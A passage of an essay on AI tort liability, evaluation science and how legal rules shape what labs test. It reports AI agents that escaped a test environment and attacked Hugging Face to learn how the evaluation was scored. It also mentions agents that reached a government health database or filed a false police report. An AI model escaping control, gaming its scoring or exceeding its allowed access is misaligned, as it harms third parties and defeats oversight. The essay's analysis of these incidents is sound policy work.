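Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use, such as gun makers. It would also be hard to decide which models count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but courts would also have to classify one that finds security flaws in complicated software and one that finds them in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks judges could distinguish them only by weighing risk against benefit,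 which courts already do in negligence cases.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could even weaken the incentive to be careful about the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, a jury might find the company not liable because it had chosen the cautious release.

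The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal that developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, which is part of his answer to the problem of bankruptcy. But an insurer would want to know the chance of a disaster before setting a price, and today's evaluations can't provide a reliable figure. Ramakrishnan would rely more on regulation before any harm occurs, with independent experts checking what developers do. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) had rejected an earlier version of that view, in which tort law mainly filled gaps until regulation arrived.

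### Punitive damages and what a system card admits

Courts add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant, and usually reserve them for malice or reckless indifference to other people's safety. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and a company generally pays only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorized it or approved it afterward.

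Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that says it released a model because it couldn't reduce the risk of egregious behavior "would invite a punitive damages award". A system card could help prove that the company knew about the risk. If Astra hurt someone through deception, for example, the plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury that Apollo concluded its own reassuring results were weak evidence, and argue that OpenAI released the model without knowing whether it was safe.

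Knowing that a test is weak is different from knowing that a product is dangerous. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and the company had not adopted inexpensive fixes. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from $125 million. The AI equivalent would be releasing a chatbot unchanged after a red-team report found that it forgets users' medicines. A system card that only calls a test inconclusive is much weaker evidence of recklessness.

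The developer's actions after the admission should matter more than the admission itself. It can argue that it took the uncertainty seriously if it told doctors about the problem, watched for bad answers and limited risky uses, but if it only published the admission, a jury could reasonably call that indifference.

Weil proposes a different use for punitive damages. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview, describes his proposal to let people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". He wants developers to pay in smaller cases for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. A court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident to make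 the developer pay for the larger risk on average.

This would require a change in the law, because the developer might not have been reckless. It might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of harm, the extra $10 billion would be 100 times the compensation. The proposal also requires a credible estimate of how likely the larger disaster was, so immature methods would again hurt whichever side had to prove that likelihood.

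### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, so the test itself caused the kind of harm that tests are meant to prevent.

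California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

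The California Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them with poor supervision in an environment with weaknesses they could exploit. It also criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments, though testers normally do that to measure dangerous capabilities. The state has a stronger argument about containment. If OpenAI couldn't predict how its agents would behave, it had more reason to build a secure test environment and watch it closely. This resembles Choi's argument that software makers should prepare for errors they can't prevent.

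OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI has, since the attack, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The point about other labs would matter in a negligence case if it showed that no better containment was available. Under *Hooper*, showing that competitors were equally careless wouldn't be enough.

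But this isn't a negligence case. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statute on public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would have to persuade a court that unsafe AI testing threatens the public in a comparable way.

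These claims avoid two of the main problems that weak methods create for an injured plaintiff. The state doesn't have to identify a customary test that OpenAI skipped, or prove that such a test would have prevented one person's injury. It can ask a judge to stop a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone else. But court orders and civil penalties don't compensate victims. Florida chose a broader approach when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance.

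### The lawsuit against five developers

Four nonprofit and advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also sued in San Francisco in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups sued under that law alone and asked for an injunction.

The complaint treats immature science as the companies' central fault. It describes their systems as black boxes that the companies don't fully understand, and it alleges that they know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". As examples of harm, it cites an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI's reply to California would be awkward to use here, because these plaintiffs agree that the problem is common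 to the leading labs and have sued five of them for it.

To sue under this statute, private parties must first show that they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court allowed an organization to meet that requirement by showing that it had spent resources responding to the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff groups will probably need a similar argument.

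Weaker evaluation science strengthens the accusation but makes a workable court order harder to write. According to the complaint, "Defendants must be stopped", but a judge can't order companies to use a reliable method of control if none exists. The judge could order outside audits, secure testing or limits on what agents can reach, but none of these would provide the missing method. Banning frontier development would go much further, and a judge would probably be reluctant to do that to a whole industry without a statute.

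The complaint also cites a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This supports Weil's claim that some of the risk is uninsurable. It also makes his insurance requirement harder to put into practice, because insurers might not offer the coverage developers would need.

### Acting on an inconclusive test

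Anthropic faced an inconclusive test result as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial that involved planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. As a precaution, it released the model with the stronger safeguards, including automated filters that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related help and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights.

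The Hand formula can justify such a decision. Suppose testing leaves a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If filters cost $20 million and would prevent 80% of the harm, they would prevent $80 million of expected harm, so leaving them out would be negligent even though the model is probably safe. If the chance were only 1%, the filters would prevent $16 million of expected harm, which is less than they cost, and the formula wouldn't require them. Experts will argue about these percentages, but a developer can't treat the chance as zero just because it couldn't measure it.

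Anthropic's decision also gave later plaintiffs an example to cite. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated its new ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. An expert could cite both companies to show that developers can take precautions under uncertainty. But AISI's attacks on every system it tested showed that filters can fail, and Anthropic's filters covered only a narrow set of catastrophic risks. They would not have helped the man who took warfarin. The equivalent precaution for him would have been a medicine list like the ones hospital software checks, whether or not anyone could measure how often the model lost earlier information.

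Several of the rules that protect developers are already ordinary law, while many that would expose them are proposals or apply only in some courts or circumstances.

| Doctrine | Effect of weak evaluation methods | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, judged by established techniques | Protects: there are few techniques for the developer to have ignored | Weil's prediction; courts can require more |
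| Customary care, as for doctors | Protects: a developer can follow any recognized school | Not the rule for AI developers |
| Ordinary but-for causation | Protects: the plaintiff can't show that a test would have found the flaw | The usual rule |
| State-of-the-art defense | Protects only if the danger itself was unknowable | Varies by state |
| Release despite a large remaining risk | Exposes: a clean result is a poor excuse for releasing the model | Some precedent, but a high bar |
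| Malfunction doctrine | Exposes: the plaintiff reaches a jury without proving which test was missing | Exists in products liability; a proposal for AI negligence |
| Relaxed causation | Exposes: the developer has no error rate with which to answer | Some courts, in some cases |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Exposes: more risk remains despite reasonable care | Untested for frontier AI |
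| Punitive damages | Exposes a developer that knew of a serious risk and did little; safeguards help its defense | Available, but hard to win |
| Unfair competition and public nuisance | Exposes: running risky tests without good controls can be the wrong itself | Pending in California |

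## How does liability change what labs choose to study?

Weak evaluation methods usually hurt the side with the burden of proof, so a developer may have a reason to keep them weak. Suppose an engineer at the warfarin developer had proposed, a year before the injury, to test whether the chatbot forgets users' medicines. A good result would have given the company evidence for its defense, and a bad result followed by a complete repair would have prevented the injury. But a bad result followed by a slow or partial repair would have left a dated report showing that the company knew about the flaw, a risk the company could avoid by not running the test.

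### Immunity for ignorance

Legal scholars worked out this incentive in cases about toxic chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, pointed out that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the courts. A person with cancer can't sue successfully without research linking the chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and if it does none, probably nobody will, which gives it what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

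The other half of the argument is a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tests carefully may earn a state-of-the-art defense, but only in some states, and only if a judge or jury agrees that the testing was good enough. If the testing falls slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defense and the plaintiff gets the unfavorable test results.

Wagner separates questions that science can't answer from questions that nobody has bothered to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need three million exposed animals and three million controls. Basic toxicity tests are far cheaper, but many manufacturers hadn't run them. Courts made plaintiffs bear both kinds of uncertainty. The gap in the warfarin developer's testing was of the second kind, because anyone could have scripted a long conversation about medicines.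 Whether a model would behave the same way if it classified a test as real use is closer to the first kind.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI. A careful testing record can prove diligence, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence of causation and of what the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators push makers of other dangerous products to test, but AI developers mostly don't have regulators who do this.

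Figures on chemicals suggest that regulators strongly influence what companies study. Wagner cites a National Research Council study from the 1980s that found enough data for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which are subject to testing rules, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Liability can't account for the difference, because it applied to all three groups. Pesticides and drugs are also designed to affect living things, so their makers had other reasons to study them, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

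Chatbots differ from chemicals in ways that weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. Wagner doubted that the argument would hold for injuries that appear immediately or have an unmistakable cause. The man who took ibuprofen has a transcript of the advice and was in hospital within days. Outsiders can also test a chatbot by talking to it, so they may find harms the developer hasn't studied. The argument fits slower, more diffuse harms better, such as emotional dependence that develops over a year or a model's help to an attacker nobody can trace.

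### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. If the lab never tests for it, plaintiffs win 30% of cases. The lab's expected cost is

20% × $100 million × 30% = $6 million

If the lab tests, finding and fixing the flaw costs $40 million. The lab spends this only if the flaw exists, which has a 20% chance, so the expected cost is $8 million. Not testing saves the lab $2 million but leaves everyone else worse off, because $8 million of work would have prevented $20 million of expected harm.

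If jurors treat the failure to test as carelessness and plaintiffs win more often, testing can become the cheaper choice for the lab. This happens once plaintiffs win more than 40% of cases, since the expected liability at that rate is $8 million (20% × $100 million × 40%).

This example assumes that the test always finds the flaw, never raises a false alarm, and costs nothing when the model is sound. It also assumes that the fix works completely, every victim sues, and winners recover exactly what they lost. It leaves out legal fees, punitive damages and lost customers, and assumes the lab cares only about money. Ramakrishnan warns against modeling AI companies as purely selfish, but thinks it equally unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

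Once the lab knows about the flaw, fixing it becomes cheaper than leaving it alone. If internal reports would let plaintiffs win 70% of cases, leaving the flaw alone has an expected cost of $70 million, while fixing it costs $40 million. Liability therefore gives the lab a strong reason to fix flaws it has already found, but little reason to look for them.

Real tests miss flaws, so it matters how a jury views a test that missed one. If the test finds only 60% of flaws, the expected cost of repairs falls to $4.8 million, but there is still an 8% chance that a flaw gets through and causes $100 million of harm.

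| How jurors treat a lab that tested and missed the flaw | Plaintiffs' success rate | Lab's cost if it tests | Lab's cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give it credit for trying | 10% | $5.6 million | $6 million |
| The testing makes no difference | 30% | $7.2 million | $6 million |
| The test reports help the plaintiffs | 60% | $9.6 million | $6 million |

Testing is now worthwhile for the lab only if an honest effort cuts the plaintiffs' success rate below 15%. A legal system can therefore encourage testing by punishing labs that don't test, or by giving more credit to labs that test but miss something. Under the second approach, some victims lose their compensation.

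### Which research each rule favors

When courts judge care by what competitors do, a lab gets the most legal protection from tests its rivals already run. A new kind of test offers less protection because skipping it does not yet look careless, and it may reveal a problem the lab must then address. The lab also has a reason to prefer tests whose results will look good in court. In *Raine*, OpenAI supports its account of its testing by pointing to "the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). A scorecard of high pass rates is easier to present to a jury than an open-ended search that found forty problems, even if the search made the model safer.

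Legal rules that depend on what a company knew, such as the duty to warn and punitive damages, favor research on harms that are already in court. OpenAI can't plausibly claim to be unaware that chatbots have mishandled suicidal users, so another test of that problem adds little to what it already knows and may help its defense. If nobody has alleged a harm yet, the first internal report on it gives the lab the knowledge these rules depend on. A lab that followed its lawyers' narrowest advice would therefore study harms thoroughly once they had led to lawsuits, but would do almost no research to anticipate new ones.

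The need to prove causation can affect how a lab releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, its logs can provide evidence that an attacker used the model. If it publishes them, anyone can run the model privately, and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. The riskier release is then harder to connect with the harm. A jury in a negligence case can hold the choice of release against the developer. Nothing in strict liability offsets the advantage of leaving no logs, which is one reason Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve the problem. Open weights also benefit researchers and small companies, and there is no evidence that any lab has published a model to avoid lawsuits.

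Lawsuits also produce information. A negligence plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong, so the lawyers have a reason to search its files. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits helped start car recalls, and other studies finding that damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it paid. The *Raine* family's lawyers have already put the length of GPT-4o's safety testing at the center of a public dispute, an issue that might not have come up in a strict liability suit.

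### Does publishing a method raise the author's own duty?

A lab that invents a test already knows that the danger exists and that the test is practical. Plaintiffs could learn this from its internal records even if it published nothing, though they might not know what to ask for. Publication therefore adds less to the lab's own duty than to its rivals'. For example, a plaintiff hurt by the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could cite Anthropic's earlier paper on testing for flattery.

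A company that publishes a test takes a risk. If it doesn't run the test on its next model, it will have to explain why, and it can't call the test obscure. Outsiders can also use the test to find flaws in the company's products. A company confident that its models do well on a test gains by publishing it, because the test makes its rivals look worse, but it has much less reason to publish a test on which its models do badly. Published methods may therefore favor problems on which at least one leading lab performs well.

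Academics and government testers don't face this choice, because they don't sell chatbots. They developed many important methods, including the multi-turn tests that the man in the warfarin case would cite. But they rarely have access to a lab's internals or private conversations, so methods that need such access depend on the labs' willingness to publish.

### What changed after the first lawsuits

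Nobody appears to have measured how much liability has changed AI labs' research. The best available evidence is the order of events, which fits more than one explanation.

The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025. That October, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which said the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests, and the GPT-5.1 system card reported results for both in November. By 2026, the company was simulating long conversations, which is close to the test the family's complaint alleges it omitted.

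Liability probably contributed to this, but the work had started earlier. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomized trial, with nearly 1,000 participants, of how chatbot use affects loneliness and dependence. The withdrawn GPT-4o update embarrassed the company in April. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Any of these could have prompted new tests without a lawsuit. Anthropic provides a partial comparison, because the early suicide suits targeted OpenAI and Character.AI. In December 2025 it too published results on suicide and self-harm, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn tests, up from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic may have been responding to the suits against its rivals or to other pressures.

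Both companies also disclosed figures that a plaintiff could use. OpenAI's October post estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Anthropic's figure of 86% implies that 14% of responses fell short. These disclosures count against the strongest version of the theory, that a company facing lawsuits would say as little as possible. But they can't show what the companies chose not to study. OpenAI might hesitate to repeat the loneliness trial now that dozens of plaintiffs could cite a bad result.

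Some companies respond to lawsuits by removing the risk without studying it further. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The change may protect teenagers better than more testing would, but the company can no longer learn from ordinary use which conversations were harming them.

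### Internal research in the social media cases

Social media companies have faced this problem for longer. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing about Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the work. The plaintiffs call this suppression, while Meta says the study's method was flawed.

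The most direct evidence that fear of liability can shape research comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. In October 2025 a judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to block or limit research findings on teenagers to reduce the company's liability, and ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the communications. Former Meta researchers made similar accusations to the U.S. Senate about studies of children in virtual reality. Meta denied them and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. Even if the accusations are true, they concern one company after an unusually damaging leak.

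In the Los Angeles trial of early 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer used Project MYST before the jury. This study by Meta and the University of Chicago found that parents' supervision had little connection with teenagers' ability to control their social media use. The jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, a day after a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). The verdict doesn't show which evidence persuaded the jurors. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict.

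The amounts at stake have since grown much larger. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle with 47 states, according to PBS News's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). An AI company's lawyers could conclude from these cases that internal research is legally risky, which would lead to less testing. They could also conclude that the most damaging evidence is a study the company stopped or ignored, which would lead to faster repairs. Nobody yet knows which conclusion the AI labs have drawn.

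A company's ignorance of a harm can also be awkward in court. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury she couldn't rule out addiction to Instagram, though she saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". After such testimony, the opposing lawyer can ask how hard the company looked for evidence.

### Secrecy with a different motive

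A lab may hide safety evidence for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

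This reason is believable because of what Anthropic left in. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including that the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold by July. A plaintiff would find that conclusion more useful than details of how Anthropic trains its models, so a company trying mainly to avoid lawsuits would have fought harder over it. But METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so Anthropic may have had little to fear from publication.

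The redactions still leave outsiders less able to check METR's reasoning. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year. Apart from noted exceptions, nothing the four participating companies removed was important to its conclusions. As AI speeds up research, more safety evidence may also be useful for building better models. Labs would then have a commercial reason to hide it, which changing liability rules would do little to reduce.

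Other laws encourage companies to disclose risks. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its securities filings, which helps explain why Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Wagner's original remedy would have shifted the burden of proof. Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), explains that a plaintiff would have to show only that the maker had skipped minimal testing, that the plaintiff's exposure to the product was normal or foreseeable, and that the product might have caused a serious injury. The maker would then have to prove that its product was harmless or couldn't have caused the injury. A maker that had tested its product comprehensively and found it safe would be immune. Berger's version would also have made managers, directors and shareholders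 personally liable.

Pierce accepts that liability discourages testing but argues that these remedies would do more harm than the problem they address. In his example, a man with cancer sues the makers of the orange juice and coffee he drank every morning. Both drinks naturally contain substances that cause cancer in rodents, and neither maker could prove that its drink was harmless. The case would depend on whether the makers had tested enough, and courts would often get that wrong. By Pierce's figures, a useful test for a chemical could cost less than $10,000, while the research and testing behind a new drug averaged about $231 million. AI evaluations have a similar range of costs, from a $10 automated run to a large human trial, and experts agree even less about how much testing is enough.

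The chemical remedies also solve a slightly different problem. The man in the warfarin case can show that the chatbot's advice led to his injury, but he has trouble proving that a test would have found the flaw. Under a narrower rule, if the developer skipped a cheap, established test for that kind of flaw, the court would presume that the test would have found it unless the developer proved otherwise. The motel in *Haft* faced a similar burden because it had no lifeguard on duty, which left no witness to how two people drowned. Such a rule would avoid most of the orange juice problem, because the plaintiff would still have to prove that the product hurt him.

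Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider added damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause. In the $100 million flaw example, damages one-third higher would raise the cost of not testing from $6 million to $8 million, the same as the cost of testing. But if plaintiffs won only 10% of cases, damages would have to quadruple. Added damages work badly for harms that are hard to trace, which the lab has the most reason not to study.

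Another of his suggestions would penalize a developer after a catastrophe if it had omitted a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The developer's directors and officers could be personally liable, which would matter if the company was bankrupt. This would be a much more severe version of Hand's narrower rule from *Hooper*. It would spread good precautions quickly, but it could also lead every lab to copy an ineffective one, as some surgeons took X-rays mainly to protect themselves in court.

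*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a court uses a lawsuit to produce the missing research. Something like this happened in West Virginia and Ohio, where DuPont settled a suit over a chemical called C8 in drinking water by paying for an independent panel of scientists. Using data from about 69,000 people, the panel found probable links between C8 and six diseases. Thousands of people then pursued claims, which DuPont and a related company settled in 2017 for about $671 million.

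A settlement of the coordinated ChatGPT cases could similarly pay for an independent study of the effects of long conversations on vulnerable users. It should be easier than the C8 study because OpenAI already has the conversations, though researchers would need to strictly protect users' privacy. It would also take years, and by then OpenAI would have replaced the models studied. The results would be more useful for deciding how to test future chatbots than for determining what hurt a particular plaintiff.

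Other proposals would pay people who can't prove that a product injured them. Berger and Aaron Twerski later suggested damages for patients whom a drug company had deprived of an informed choice. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'* (Bernstein 2005) criticizes their proposal. Berger and Twerski drew on the Bendectin litigation, an uncomfortable example because the maker withdrew the drug under pressure from lawsuits and studies did not show that it caused birth defects. A similar rule for chatbots could compensate millions of users who weren't told about a weakness that never harmed them.

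### Letting other people look

A legislature could instead require outside evaluation, so that the lab no longer decides alone whether its models are tested. Ramakrishnan ultimately favors this remedy because he doubts that any change to liability can cancel the incentives liability creates. The figures on pesticides and drugs support his view. But regulation can also penalize companies for knowing about dangers. Wagner (2004) argues that existing laws add to companies' burdens when they reveal a danger, and that companies will also spend money discrediting public research. A testing rule should therefore apply before release and to every comparable developer, so that a lab can't avoid it by staying ignorant.

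Evaluators also need enough independence to report bad news. Ramakrishnan notes that former lab employees founded many of the leading testing groups, and suspects that some of these founders still hold shares in the companies. A government could pay evaluators from a fee on all large developers and choose who evaluates which lab. It could also receive an unredacted report, which would have solved part of the problem with METR's assessment without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

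A researcher who tries to break a chatbot's safeguards may violate its terms of service, lose the account, and worry about laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy doesn't bind private companies, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for bad medical advice or flattery, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

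This protection addresses Wagner's problem directly, because outsiders who find a flaw don't become liable for it. Once they can produce the missing evidence, a lab gains much less by not looking for it. The main drawback is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Lawmakers could limit the protection to people who avoid harming others, don't keep private data, and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw. The protection would do little for questions that require access to a model's internals.

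### Keeping safety research out of court

A privilege for internal safety research would stop plaintiffs from using some of what a lab learns about its own products. Hospitals already have a similar privilege under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send reports about errors to certified safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports, though the ordinary medical record stays available. Congress hoped that doctors would discuss mistakes more honestly if plaintiffs couldn't quote those discussions in malpractice suits.

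Courts have been reluctant to create such a privilege for companies in general. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a cruise company to give an injured worker the minutes of the ship's safety meetings. It reasoned that fear of lawsuits would rarely stop companies from holding routine safety reviews, since they have plenty of other reasons to prevent accidents. Wagner's figures on untested chemicals suggest that the court was too optimistic about harms that take years to appear.

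On the present evidence, a broad privilege for AI safety research would do more harm than good. The labs are still testing and publishing unflattering results even though dozens of plaintiffs are suing them. A privilege would hide the documents that best show what a developer knew, and it would encourage companies to label ordinary product decisions as safety research. The findings about Meta's lawyers show how a privilege can help suppress a study.

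A narrower version might be worth trying for harms that nobody has studied yet. A lab could keep its engineers' written analysis confidential if it sent the results promptly to a regulator and acted on them. Plaintiffs would still get the test scores, the transcripts and the record of the release decision. In the warfarin case, the injured man could prove that the developer had seen its chatbot forget a user's medicines, but the developer could withhold the memo in which its engineers debated the cause.
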